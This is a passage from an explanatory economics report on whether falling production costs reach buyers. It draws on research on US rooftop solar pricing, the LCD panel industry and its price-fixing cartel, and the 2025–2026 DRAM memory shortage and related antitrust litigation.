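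Australian installers commonly charge the equivalent of about one US dollar a watt before subsidies, for systems with panels from the same Chinese factories. American tariffs account for perhaps 30 cents of the $3 difference between American and Australian prices. Most of the rest comes from selling, financing, paperwork and labour, and from what installers can charge when customers do not shop around.

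### Do installers pass savings on?

Installers could in principle be keeping what they save on modules. Two studies offer evidence on this, both using changes in government policy as the test.

Pless and van Benthem (2019), in *Pass-Through as a Test for Market Power*, studied the California Solar Initiative, which paid a lump sum toward each new system. The payment dropped in steps, at different times in different utilities' territories, while other influences on price moved smoothly, so comparing prices around the steps isolates the effect of the subsidy. Public price data for leased systems were unreliable, so Pless and van Benthem transcribed about 2,000 lease contracts and calculated what each household would pay over the full term.

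Households that bought their systems received about 78 cents of each extra subsidy dollar. For those that leased, the price fell by $1.53.

A pass-through rate above 1 points to market power because, unlike the competitive formula, a monopolist's formula can produce one if the demand curve flattens enough as sales grow. Pless and van Benthem considered other explanations, such as unit costs that fall with output, prices that move only in round steps and firms that overstate their claims, and judged them unlikely here. The shape of the demand curve they estimated was broadly consistent with the result, though with a range of caveats. Leasing was also concentrated, with SolarCity, Vivint and other large firms that combined finance with installation doing much of it.

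So the lessees did well from the subsidy and still faced sellers with market power.

Houde and Wang examined the reverse case, a cost increase. Between 2012 and 2018 the United States imposed several rounds of duties on Chinese modules. Using records of home installations, they estimated a model in which manufacturers sell to installers, installers sell to households, and both add markups. By removing the duties on Chinese makers from the model, they estimated that a $1 duty had raised the price of an installed system by $1.16 and that households would have installed 24.7% more capacity without the duties.

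| Effect of removing the duties on Chinese makers | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| American households | +413 |
| American installers | +342 |
| Chinese manufacturers | +356 |
| American manufacturers | −9 |
| US tariff revenue | −508 |

*The Incidence of the US-China Solar Trade War* (Wang and Houde, 2026), the published version, concludes that the burden fell disproportionately on American consumers. In the 2024 figures, households bear the largest loss, but only about 37% of the private total, and installers and Chinese firms split the rest almost evenly. Prices rose by more than the duty, but sellers still lost because they sold fewer systems. In the sample, which covers about a fifth of home solar capacity, the United States was about $240 million worse off after counting the duty revenue but before counting any climate damage.

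These estimates come from a model. Houde and Wang could not see what installers paid for modules, so they inferred it from the module's share of the installed price, about 18% in 2012 and 15% in 2018. The pass-through rate of 1.16 still held when they assumed that Chinese firms had avoided half of the duties. The rate was higher where incomes were higher, which fits Weyl and Fabinger's guess that richer buyers face higher pass-through.

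The expiry of the 30% federal tax credit for purchased home systems at the end of 2025 provides a cruder test. EnergySage's estimate of the time a system takes to pay for itself rose from 7.4 years in the third quarter to 10.4 in the fourth, when most installers could no longer finish new jobs before the deadline. Losing the credit raises a household's net cost by 43%, which would have lengthened the payback time from 7.4 years to 10.6 if installers had kept their prices the same. Installers therefore appear to have cut prices very little, leaving households to bear nearly all of the loss. But fully booked installers had no reason to offer discounts, so prices may fall later.

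The evidence suggests that American installers pass on most of a change in cost or subsidy but charge high prices throughout. A cheaper module makes a home system cheaper, but a saving of a few cents is small relative to a price of $4.

### Cheap solar power and the electricity bill

An American home with rooftop solar saves an estimated $1,987 a year on energy, according to a Berkeley Lab study reported by PV Tech. At that rate, a system bought at the 2024 median price would pay for itself in about 14 years without a subsidy, and one bought at the Australian price would take less than four.

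Households without panels can gain only if grid power gets cheaper. In most wholesale markets, the most expensive plant needed in a given hour sets the price for all plants. Solar farms burn no fuel, so on sunny days they displace gas and coal plants and the midday price drops, sometimes to zero. After sunset, fuel-burning plants set the price again. Lower midday prices also hurt panel owners, who all sell at the same time. JA Solar's managers named low midday power prices as one reason for the slowdown in commercial rooftop projects in China.

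Wholesale power is only one part of an electricity bill. Suppose a household pays $150 a month, of which $50 buys the electricity, $70 pays for the grid and $30 covers taxes and the retailer's costs. If solar cuts the wholesale cost by 30% and the retailer passes on the full saving, the bill falls by $15, or 10%. The grid costs the same whatever the wholesale price, much like the last stretch of cable in broadband.

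Grid charges may even rise. Many utilities recover their fixed network costs through a charge on each kilowatt-hour, so when homes with panels buy less, the charge has to go up for everyone else. The effect is strongest where owners receive the full retail price for power they send back, since that price includes the cost of wires they still use. California cut the rate new owners receive for this power, and the share of new home systems there that included a battery rose from 14% in 2023 to 57% in 2024, as households began storing power to use in the evening.

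How much customers gain from cheap midday power also depends on their tariff. A customer on a flat rate pays the same at noon as at eight in the evening, and benefits only through a small reduction in the yearly average price, if the retailer lowers the rate at all. Customers on hourly prices can save by charging a car or heating water at noon, but they need a suitable meter and an electricity use large enough to be worth shifting.

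## Television panels: a full account of who gained

Records are much better for the flat panels in televisions and computers than for solar modules, where Houde and Wang had to estimate what American installers paid. A liquid crystal display (LCD) panel is a pair of glass sheets with a thin layer between them that blocks or lets through light from a lamp behind. The market-research firm Display Search tracked the prices, sales and production costs of the large panels sold worldwide from 2001 to 2011, along with every major maker's factories. In *Welfare Gains from Product and Process Innovations*, Igami, Kusaka and colleagues (2025) used these records to work out who gained as panels got cheaper. Buyers got about four fifths of the gains, and the makers as a group spent more on factories than they earned from them in those years.

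### Markups without guesswork

Most studies of market power have no cost data. They estimate how buyers respond to price, assume how firms compete, and infer the unit cost from the two. A firm that sets its price independently and faces a demand elasticity of 6 maximizes profit by charging 6/5, or 1.2, times its unit cost, so a researcher who sees a price of $120 infers a cost of $100. If the firms are secretly fixing prices, the true cost is lower and the inferred markup is too small.

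Igami and colleagues did not need the assumption because they had cost estimates from Display Search, whose analysts visited the factories every year and maintained an engineering model of each one. For a given panel at a given factory, the model adds up the cost of glass, electronics, labour and power at that quarter's prices and allows for defective output. Buyers and sellers in the wholesale market used the estimates as a reference. The estimates do not come from the firms' books, and they leave out depreciation and research.

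To measure what buyers gained, Igami and colleagues estimated a demand model in which each buyer picks the panel with the highest value of

u = −a·P + s + b·ln R + k + e

Here P is the price, s the value of the panel's size class, R its sharpness in pixels per inch, k the combined effect of lamp type, maker and date, and e the buyer's own taste. The weight a measures how much a dollar matters to the buyer and is smaller for richer buyers. Popular panels can be expensive because they are popular, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Igami and colleagues therefore relied largely on price differences caused by production costs. They found elasticities of about 6 for notebook and monitor panels and 9 for television panels, so a maker that charged 1% more than its rivals lost about 6–9% of its sales.

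A buyer's expected surplus in dollars is then

(1/a) · ln Σ exp(V)

where V measures how attractive the panels in one size class are and the sum runs over all the classes. A lower price or a better panel raises V. So does a new panel that nobody needed, which is a known weakness of such models. When Igami and colleagues kept the number of products constant, the share of the total gain that came from new products fell from 71% to 64%.

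### Who got the savings

The average cost of making a square metre of panel fell 77%, from $3,015 to $692, while the average price fell 88.1%, so the average markup roughly halved. For monitors, the average panel price fell by $584 and the average cost by only $174, so most of the price cut came from lower margins for the panel makers.

Buyers' surplus rose from about $1 billion in the first quarter of 2001 to $26 billion in the last quarter of 2011, an increase of about $100 billion at an annual rate. Two thirds of the increase came from televisions. The totals for the eleven years are as follows.

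| Billion dollars, 2001–2011 | Buyers' surplus | Makers' profit before factory costs | Buyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook panels | 94.8 | 27.4 | 78% |
| Monitor panels | 149.2 | 53.7 | 74% |
| Television panels | 242.9 | 37.3 | 87% |
| All | 486.8 | 118.4 | 80% |

The makers spent $123.7 billion on new factories in the same years, about $5 billion more than the profit in the table. Many of those factories kept earning money after 2011, so the shortfall overstates their loss.

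In an earlier draft of their study, Igami, Kusaka and colleagues (2024) attributed about half of the 77% cost reduction to panel makers' own improvements and the rest to cheaper inputs. At one Samsung plant, the cost of a 17-inch monitor panel fell from $231 to $64. The cost of materials in each good panel fell from $150 to $38, and waste from defects fell from $32 a panel to $2 as engineers tuned the machines. Sheet glass got cheaper more slowly than most other inputs. Only a handful of firms make it, and Igami and colleagues suspect that these firms kept some of the gains from their own innovations.

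### A race that most makers lost

Panel factories come in generations, defined by the size of the glass sheet they can process. A larger sheet yields more panels for little extra handling, and only the newer plants could make televisions above 40 inches. Igami and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the industry had stayed with the generations available in early 2001. They found that the newer generations had added $113 billion to the combined surplus of buyers and makers by 2011, of which buyers got $92 billion.

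Whether the factories paid off for their owners depends on the discount rate, the yearly return investors require for waiting for their money. Igami and colleagues assumed the gains would continue after 2011 at the level of that year's last quarter. At a rate of 5%, the makers' extra profit was worth $58.5 billion in 2001 money and the factories cost $92.1 billion, a net loss of $33.7 billion. The industry broke even only at a rate of 3.18%, and the true return was lower because the calculation leaves out research spending.

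Firms kept building because each one took its rivals' plans into account. If the others built and LG did not, LG would have lost sales to cheaper and larger panels. Compared with being the only firm not to build, building was worth $25.5 billion to LG and $11.7 billion to Samsung at a 5% discount rate. At 10%, LG still gained $2.8 billion, while Samsung came out slightly behind. The other five major firms (AU Optronics, Chi Mei, Chunghwa and HannStar of Taiwan, and Sharp of Japan) all lost money at 5%. An agreement to slow down would have helped the industry overall, but the two strongest firms had no reason to sign it.

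At a 10% discount rate, LG's return is the closest thing to a lasting rent in these results, but it is small compared with the $110 billion that buyers gained from the same factories.

### The crystal cartel

The makers tried to stop competing on price. After demand for computers slumped in 2001 and panel prices fell, AU Optronics organised a cartel with the three other Taiwanese firms, Samsung and LG. From October 2001, managers met every month to set target prices. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Taiwan-Based AU Optronics Corporation Sentenced to Pay $500 Million Criminal Fine*, they met in hotel conference rooms, karaoke bars and tea rooms around Taiwan. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that the European Commission counted about 60 of these "Crystal meetings". The firms agreed on price ranges and minimum prices, and shared their production plans.

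Igami and colleagues tested whether the cartel worked by comparing the actual average price with the prices their model predicts under monopoly and under independent price-setting.

| Average panel price | Actual | Monopoly | Independent price-setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2001 – September 2004 | $398 | $393 | $290 |
| October 2004 – December 2011 | $249 | $383 | $241 |

In the earlier period buyers paid about $108, or 37%, more than they would have under competition, and the actual price was statistically indistinguishable from the monopoly price. The two prices stopped matching in September 2004, about a year and a half before the meetings ended. New factories were opening rapidly by then, and members with capacity to fill had strong reasons to undercut the agreed prices. The prices had started to match three quarters before the meetings began, which fits an expert report from the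 later litigation suggesting that some attempts to fix prices came before October 2001.

Igami and colleagues also ran the model with competition in every quarter. Relative to that scenario, the cartel cost buyers about $34 billion and raised makers' profits by about $13 billion. The difference is the value lost from sales that never happened. The harm may have been larger, because a preliminary companion study by Igami and two co-authors finds that firms would have had more incentive to innovate without the cartel.

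In February 2006 Samsung and LG asked the American and European authorities for leniency. Samsung, the first to provide information, escaped a European fine. The European Commission fined the other five firms a total of €648.9 million, according to its *Antitrust* (2010). Chimei InnoLux, the successor to Chi Mei, received the largest fine, €300 million, according to Agence Europe's *€648 million fine imposed on LCD panel producers* (2010). Out-Law's *Chinese regulator fines six LCD screen makers over price fixing* reports that China fined the six firms 353 million yuan, or about £35 million.

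AU Optronics lost the American case at trial. In September 2012 a San Francisco court fined it $500 million, matching the largest American antitrust fine at the time, and sentenced two former executives to three years in prison each. Prosecutors had asked for $1 billion and ten-year sentences. Elias (2012), in *Taiwan co. fined $500 million for LCD price fixing*, reported that the judge refused partly because the company had already paid to settle a class action. By then, American fines in the case totaled $1.39 billion across eight companies. All the government fines together come to roughly $2.3 billion, about a sixth of the estimated extra profit, though the companies also paid settlements to customers.

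### Fewer firms, still competing

Mergers can also weaken competition, but makers often defend them by arguing that larger firms innovate more. Igami and colleagues tested this argument by simulating mergers among the seven major firms in every possible order, 4,803 mergers in all. They assumed that a merged firm keeps both partners' products and factories and gains no new efficiencies.

Nearly every merger would have reduced the combined surplus of buyers and makers. A merger of Samsung and LG, the most harmful of the 21 possible first mergers, would have reduced it by $15.3 billion (1%). That merger would have raised the firms' total private gain from investing by 18%, because the merged firm would no longer lose part of its gains to its closest rival. But 14 of the 21 first mergers, and two thirds of all the mergers, would have lowered the private gain from investing.

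But the average merger reduced total surplus by less than 2% as long as at least two major firms remained, while merging the last two reduced it by 9% on average. Compared with the 37% overcharge under the cartel, these figures suggest that whether firms compete matters more than how many there are. The simulation cannot show whether a merger makes a cartel easier to run, which is one of the main worries about mergers.

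### From the factory to the shop

The buyers in these calculations include set makers and shops as well as households. To find out whether households got their share, Igami and colleagues collected American retail prices from product reviews in outlets such as CNET and PC Magazine, for 14 combinations of product and size. They then fitted

retail price = ρ · panel price + product effect + year effect + error

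The pass-through rate ρ was 0.96, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.08. Versions of the equation without the product effects, the year effects or both gave rates between 1.27 and 1.85. None of these rates suggests that set makers and shops kept the savings. But the retail prices are approximate, and the year effects would hide a change in margins that affected every product alike.

The set makers had little choice, because the largest television brand had no more than a fifth of the market and an unsold set lost value every month as panels got cheaper.

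Official statistics show an even steeper fall in prices, because they adjust for quality. The American consumer price index for televisions fell by more than 95% between the late 1990s and the early 2020s. When a shop stops selling a set that the Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks, the bureau picks a replacement and estimates what the difference in features is worth. Suppose a 50-inch set at $420 replaces a 40-inch set at $400, and the larger screen is worth $100. The bureau compares $420 with $500, the old price plus the value of the larger screen, and records a fall of 16%, although the sticker price rose by 5%.

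Between 2001 and 2011 the average price of a television panel fell by 51%, but the price per square metre fell by 91% because the average panel grew from 15 to 35 inches. Adjusting for sharpness and lamp type as well brings the fall to 92%. Households used much of the saving to buy bigger screens, so their spending on televisions fell far less than the official price index.

### Selling the viewer

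With so little to earn on the set itself, some brands looked for income after the sale. Makers of internet-connected televisions can sell advertisements on the home screen, run free channels with commercials, and take a cut of the subscriptions that viewers buy through the set. Many sets also identify what is on the screen by matching samples of the picture against a library of programmes. Advertisers pay for this viewing data to learn who saw which commercial.

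The American brand Vizio was an early example. In 2017 it paid $2.2 million to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission and New Jersey that it had collected viewing data from 11 million televisions without the owners' consent. In the third quarter of 2021 it made a gross profit of about $57 million from advertising, data and related services, and about $26 million from devices. Walmart bought the company for $2.3 billion in 2024. That year Roku, which makes streaming players and the software in many brands' televisions, sold its devices for less than they cost to supply and kept more than half of about $3.5 billion in platform revenue, mostly from advertising and subscriptions, as gross profit.

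Advertising income works like a cut in the cost of each set. If a set costs $300 to make and will bring in $60 of advertising income over its life, competing makers will sell it for about $240. Buyers get the $60 up front and give up attention and data in return. A price index that ignores the advertisements counts the lower price as a pure gain. A brand whose customers rarely switch systems can keep more of the $60, while an entrant without an advertising business has to match the $240 price at a loss.

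### Three Chinese makers

Panel production has since moved to China. Igami and colleagues cite reports that subsidies covered 50–70% of Chinese display makers' investment costs. According to Kwon's *中 패널값 줄줄이 인상…삼성·LG, 연말 TV 마진 부담 커진다* (2026), Samsung's display arm left the LCD business in 2022, and LG's sold its Guangzhou plant to the Chinese maker TCL CSOT and gave up television LCDs in 2025. TrendForce's *New 8.6-Gen Fabs Accelerate Capacity Shift, Putting Smaller LCD Lines Under Pressure* (2026) forecasts that AU Optronics and Innolux, the two big remaining Taiwanese makers, will each hold about 9% of this year's LCD capacity. Omdia's *Chinese panel makers dominate 98-/100-inch TVs panel market boosting China's TV sector* (2024) called the television panel business an oligopoly. BOE, TCL CSOT, HKC and other Chinese firms made 70–85% of the 65-, 75- and 85-inch panels.

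These makers have learned to hold back output. In September 2022 the price of a 55-inch panel hit a record low of $81, after Chinese firms had spent years selling below cost to win market share. They then ran their factories at about 60% of capacity, the lowest rate in 15 years, and the price rose to around $130 in 2023 even though television sales were falling, according to Asia Economy's *Shaking LCD Panels in China... Korean Companies Breaking a Sweat*. Counterpoint Research (2026) finds that prices per unit of area have stayed in a narrow range for nearly three years. Around the 2026 Lunar New Year the three largest makers planned to stop their assembly plants for five to ten days. TrendForce expected this to lower capacity use to 87.7% (*Lunar New Year Production Cuts in China*, 2026), which is still higher than solar makers' rate. TrendForce also expected no major new television panel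 capacity, so a shortage could raise prices without any agreement among the firms.

*TV businesses of Samsung, LG face mounting pressure* (Nam, 2026) reports that a 65-inch panel now sells for $173 and that Omdia puts the cash cost of making one, without its backlight, at $116.80. If both figures refer to the same unfinished panel, it sells for about 1.5 times its cash cost. In 2011, the average television panel sold for roughly what it cost to make. Part of the current margin has to pay for the factories.

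In August and September 2026, TCL CSOT, HKC and BOE told customers that some prices would rise. They had never before sent such notices in writing, according to Kuo's *China's LCD trio flexes newfound pricing power as Taiwan panel makers retreat* (2026). Their costs are rising, which Omdia's *65-Inch LCD TV Panel Cost to Rise 6.5% in 4Q26* (2026) links to spending on AI servers that has made printed circuit boards scarce. Even so, panel prices did not change in October or November because television brands refused to pay more while demand was weak, according to Eastmoney's *集邦咨询：需求降温，11月电视、显示器及笔电面板价格或全面持平* (2026). Omdia expects the makers to get their price increase in December.

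If they do, the brands will be affected first. Samsung's television and appliance business lost 200 billion won in the third quarter. LG's television business made 146.7 billion won, but it told investors it would struggle to pass higher costs on to buyers of its cheaper sets, where Chinese brands such as TCL and Hisense compete hard on price.

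## DRAM memory chips: gluts, cartels and the shortage of 2026

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory of a computer or phone, which holds the data the processor is using and loses it when the power is off. For about fifty years, DRAM had one of the steepest cost declines of any industry, and its makers passed nearly all of the savings on to buyers. But in little more than a year to autumn 2026, the average price roughly quadrupled although the chips cost little more to make, and three firms collected most of the extra profit.

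### From more than $1 million a gigabit to 25 cents

In the mid-1970s a 4,096-bit chip sold for several dollars, so a gigabit (about a billion bits) would have cost more than $1 million. Before the current shortage a gigabit cost 20 to 30 cents, according to MS Hwang of the research firm Counterpoint, cited in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

Some of the fall came from practice. Even a little dirt or a small error can ruin a chip, and as much as 90% of the output can be faulty when a new chip goes into production. That share can drop below 10% as engineers find the causes. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured how quickly this happens and how much of the knowledge reaches competitors. They used quarterly sales data for the 32 firms that sold DRAM on the open market between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of chip.

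They had no data on costs, so they inferred them by assuming Cournot competition, in which

c = P · (1 − s/ε)

Here c is a firm's marginal cost, P the market price, s the firm's market share and ε the elasticity of demand, which they set at 1.8. At a price of $10, a firm with 20% of the market must have a cost of $8.89 and a firm with 5% a cost of $9.72. They then estimated how c falls with experience, E:

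c = v · E^(−b), with E = own output + α · (output of other firms at home) + γ · (output of firms abroad)

All outputs are cumulative, and v is specific to the firm. Firms learn only from their own production if α and γ are 0, and learn as much from a rival's chip as from one of their own if both are 1.

Costs fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of experience. The averages for α and γ were 0.28 and 0.32, so a firm learned about three times as much from each chip it made as from each chip a rival made, and the rival's country made no clear difference. But rivals together make far more chips than any one firm. For a firm with 10% of world output, experience is 10 + 0.3 × 90 = 37, and 27 of the 37 come from rivals. Most of what a firm knew was therefore available to everyone, which helps explain why cost savings became industry-wide price cuts.

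Learning can lead a firm to cut prices before its costs fall. Each chip made today lowers the cost of later ones, so c in the formula is the current cost minus the value of those future savings. A firm may therefore sensibly sell a new chip for less than it costs to make, passing part of the future savings to the first buyers.

The average of 20% is more reliable than the estimates for single generations. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the learning rate fell from 18% to 1% for the 1-megabit chip and rose from 19% to 32% for the 4-megabit chip, because output and time grow together. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, also on DRAM, found smaller learning effects after accounting for each firm making several products. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber 1998) studied a different memory chip, the EPROM, and also found significant spillovers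 but more learning within the firm.

Production experience explains only a small part of the long decline. At 20% per doubling of output, a fall from $1 million to 25 cents would take nearly 70 doublings. Most of the decline came from new generations of chips, each of which held four times as many bits as the last. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation helped with the next in only two of seven cases. That gave newcomers a fresh chance with each generation. Seven firms entered with the 64-kilobit chip, while five left.

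### Why the price swings

A new memory factory costs many billions of dollars and takes two years or more to build. Chipmakers order factories when prices are high, so they order at about the same time and the factories open together. Chips from different makers follow a common standard, so a computer maker can switch suppliers over a small difference in price. Unsold stock loses value quickly. In a glut, the price falls towards the cost of running the factories, as it does with solar modules.

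In the short run, buyers also react very little to price, because a server or a phone does not work without memory. If the short-run elasticity of demand were 0.25, an invented but plausible figure, a 10% surplus of chips would lower the price by about 32%, and a 10% shortage would raise it by about 52%.

Gluts have driven out most DRAM producers. Of the 32 firms in Irwin and Klenow's data, 16 were American, ten Japanese, three Korean and three European, and an average of 18 firms made each chip. Intel, an early leader, left the business in 1985. Hyundai and LG combined their memory divisions in 1999 into the firm now called SK Hynix. The German maker Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009. Elpida, which had taken over the DRAM lines of NEC, Hitachi and Mitsubishi, went bankrupt in 2012, and Micron, the last large American producer, bought it. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron now make nearly all the DRAM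 sold outside China.

### Two attempts to hold prices up

Governments made the first attempt to limit supply. In 1986 the United States, whose chipmakers were losing to Japanese ones, obtained an agreement under which Japan's government pressed its firms to produce less. Irwin and Klenow estimate that for 64- and 256-kilobit chips, this had about the same effect as a 25% rise in Japanese costs.

The second was a criminal price-fixing cartel. Between about 1998 and June 2002, managers at the main DRAM firms coordinated the prices they charged large computer makers such as Dell and Hewlett-Packard. Samsung paid an American fine of $300 million, Hynix $185 million, Infineon of Germany $160 million and Elpida $84 million. Micron avoided a fine by cooperating first. The European Commission fined producers a further €331 million in 2010. The cartel had mixed success. Industry revenue fell by more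 than half in 2001, while the firms were still in contact. As with LCD panels, an agreement on prices was hard to keep when every firm needed to keep its factories busy.

The last bust came after the pandemic, when sales of phones and computers slumped. In 2023 SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won, and Samsung's chip division lost nearly 15 trillion won, or about $11 billion. Micron and SK Hynix announced output cuts in late 2022, and Samsung followed in April 2023. The cuts saved money immediately, but the factories that the firms put off in those years would have been opening about now.

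### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

The shortage began with DDR4 and LPDDR4, the previous generation of memory for computers and phones. Makers were phasing out these chips in the first half of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Micron Achieves Record Performance Amid Surging Memory Prices*. Prices of these chips rose first, and the increase then spread to all ordinary DRAM.

AI had meanwhile raised demand in two ways. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM that sit beside the AI chip and use about three times as much silicon per bit as ordinary memory. AI agents also need ordinary servers, because they carry out long tasks by running ordinary software. AI data centres now have about two AI chips for each general-purpose processor, down from four, and the newest Nvidia systems attach nearly three times as much DRAM to each general-purpose processor as the previous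 generation did, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

The table gives estimates of industry-wide DRAM revenue by the market-research firm TrendForce. The starting figure comes from TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). The later growth rates come from I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* and Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) and *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The two middle figures are calculated from those rates.

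| Quarter | DRAM revenue (billion dollars) | Change on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 41.4 | +31% |
| Fourth, 2025 | about 54 | +29% |
| First, 2026 | about 97 | about +81% |
| Second, 2026 | 154.7 | +60% |
| Third, 2026 | 192.6 | +25% |

Counterpoint's revenue figure for the latest quarter is slightly higher, at just under $200 billion, up 369% from a year earlier. Hardly any of the recent growth came from volume, as shipments of bits rose only about 4% on the previous quarter, according to 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026). The average price reached $1.90 a gigabit. Even if makers shipped a fifth more bits than a year earlier, that price must have nearly quadrupled, from about 50 cents. Hwang's 20 to 30 cents probably describes ordinary memory before the rise began.

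The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, the current standard for computers, rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The old 8-gigabit DDR4 chip reached a record $27.50 in October, about twenty times its price in early 2025, and now costs more per gigabit than the DDR5 chip.

Most of the extra revenue became profit. *SK Hynix's record quarter* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the company's third-quarter revenue passed 100 trillion won (about $75 billion), up 328% from a year earlier, with an operating margin of 80%. The margin a year earlier was 47%. Those figures imply that revenue rose by about 80 trillion won and costs by about 8 trillion, so roughly 90% of the increase was profit. The quarter's operating profit was about ten times the company's loss for all of 2023. Under a 2025 agreement with its unions, SK Hynix sets aside 10% of operating profit for employee bonuses,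 which would come to about $6 billion for the quarter.

Samsung earned a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won, about $80 billion, in the same quarter, although its phone and network business made a loss.

### Who pays

Data-centre owners pay the largest part. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that the big cloud companies' capital spending will rise 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, and that memory, including flash storage chips, will take 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If 2025 spending is set at 100, these forecasts imply that memory spending would rise from 93 in 2026 to 202 in 2027 while all other spending would fall from 105 to 95, so the whole increase in the 2027 budget would go to memory makers.

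Households pay for memory when they buy phones and computers. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds eight 16-gigabit chips, which together cost about $70 at contract prices in October 2025 and $384 in September 2026. The increase is more than the maker and the shop earn on a cheap laptop, so they cannot absorb it. Apple and other sellers have raised prices, according to Law360's *Major Chipmakers Sued For Price-Fixing Amid 'RAMpocalypse'*, and worldwide shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20% in the third quarter. TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* finds that buyers are switching to smaller memory modules to stay within budget.

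The two groups compete for capacity at the same factories. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called it "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM sits in personal computers. After a backlash, he said people had taken the remark out of context.

### Scarcity or restraint?

Much of this profit looks like rent. Prices in the third quarter of 2025 already gave SK Hynix a 47% margin, which is probably enough to justify a new factory. If so, everything above that quarter's price of 50 cents a gigabit is rent. That is about 75% of the current price, and close to $150 billion in a single quarter. It is harder to tell whether the rent arose because factories were full or because three firms kept factories scarce.

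Several facts suggest that factories were running at full capacity. Makers' stocks were almost gone by late 2025 and at historic lows by the second quarter of 2026, so they were not holding back finished chips. Demand surprised them as well, since late in 2025 Counterpoint forecast 2026 sales of a little over $400 billion for all memory, including flash, but DRAM alone brought in about $444 billion in the first nine months of the year. To meet that demand, firms would have had to start building in 2023, when they were losing money on every sale.

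Producers outside the big three could not make up the shortfall either. When a cartel cuts output, outsiders normally expand and take its customers. But the share of revenue held by CXMT, a state-backed Chinese firm and the fourth-largest maker, slipped from 10% in the second quarter to 9% in the third. American export controls keep CXMT from buying the most advanced equipment, so its failure to gain share is weaker evidence against a cartel than it would be in an open market.

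Market shares have been less stable than a cartel would want. SK Hynix's share fell from 39% in the second quarter of 2025 to 26% a year later, according to GamesBeat's *DRAM chip prices expected to rise again as agentic AI grows*, then recovered to 29%. The company had specialised in HBM, and ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that HBM prices fell over that year while ordinary DRAM prices surged. Han (2026) points out in *DRAM price surge lifts Samsung and Micron as SK Hynix loses share* that Samsung and Micron gained more from the surge.

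The same price gap can support the opposite case. If ordinary memory had become so profitable, makers had a reason to move production back to it from HBM, and a slow return might mean that they were holding back supply to keep the price high. However, HBM contracts run for a year or more, and Micron did shift towards ordinary server memory. The other grounds for suspicion are that three firms hold 88% of the market, that all three cut output within a few months of one another in the last bust, and that some of their predecessors have criminal convictions for collusion.

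The size of the profit does not show whether the firms are colluding. With Irwin and Klenow's demand elasticity of 1.8, the margin over marginal cost would be 19% of the price for three equal firms competing independently and 56% for a perfect cartel. SK Hynix's 80% margin exceeds both, so buyers today must be much less sensitive to price than that elasticity implies. With such buyers, a cartel would earn a margin this high, but so would competing firms whose factories are full.

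A California court will examine a claim that the three makers conspired to restrict the supply of ordinary DRAM. A group of consumers and small businesses, which now numbers 17, sued them in June 2026 (Matei (2026), *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit against Samsung*). The makers called the suit a "repackaged version" of one from 2018, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*. In 2022 an appeals court ruled in the earlier case that similar production cuts were not evidence of an agreement, since each firm might have made them for its own reasons. James (2026), in *Inside the history of DRAM price-fixing lawsuits*, notes that federal courts have twice refused to infer an agreement from parallel cuts, and that the new plaintiffs rely on the shift to HBM as the evidence those cases lacked.

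In November Judge Noël Wise let the case go ahead. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit* (2026) reports that Wise found the alleged conspiracy plausible and the case different from the earlier one. Tom's Hardware's *Judge denies motion to dismiss DRAM price-fixing lawsuit* quotes Wise comparing the makers to "hawks flying in formation". At this stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual claims as true, so the ruling is not a finding that anyone colluded.

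Three firms that remember the 2023 glut may each decide, legally and without any contact, to build less capacity than 18 firms would have. But this restraint probably explains the smaller part of the price increase. With the invented elasticity of 0.25, 10% more capacity would have lowered the third-quarter price from $1.90 to about $1.30, still more than twice its level a year before. Most of the increase therefore looks like scarcity rent, with a smaller part due to having so few firms.

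### How long the rent can last

At $1.90, a gigabit costs about what it did in 2010, so a year of shortage reversed some fifteen years of price declines, even though nothing about making the chips got worse. Cost declines had reached buyers because some maker usually had spare capacity to fill, and that capacity disappeared within months. When factories are full, lowering the cost of each chip only raises the makers' profit. DRAM has an advantage over most products in a shortage because its savings mostly come from fitting more bits on the same silicon, which also increases supply.

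The main new factories will not open until 2028, according to Counterpoint, and Samsung warned in August that the shortage could last until then (Amir (2026), *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*). But price increases have slowed. TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary DRAM would rise 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026 and 10–15% in the fourth. Peter Shu, the chairman of the memory-module maker Transcend, expects prices to level off, while TrendForce expects increases to speed up again early in 2027.

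High prices are also funding new competition. CXMT's 9% share was worth around $18 billion in the third quarter. Hwang (2025) warned that the windfall could speed up China's drive to make its own chips. A similar drive in LCD panels ended with the Korean firms leaving the business.

Long-term contracts will decide who bears the next swing in DRAM prices. SK Hynix has signed them with 14 large customers. 第一财经's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports that price ceilings in such agreements now cover nearly half of all DRAM purchases, and that the big American cloud companies placed extra orders once they had signed. The ceilings protect the largest buyers from further price rises and leave fewer chips for everyone else to bid on. Counterpoint expects the contracts to support prices through 2027, so the protected customers may pay more than the market price when the new factories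 open.

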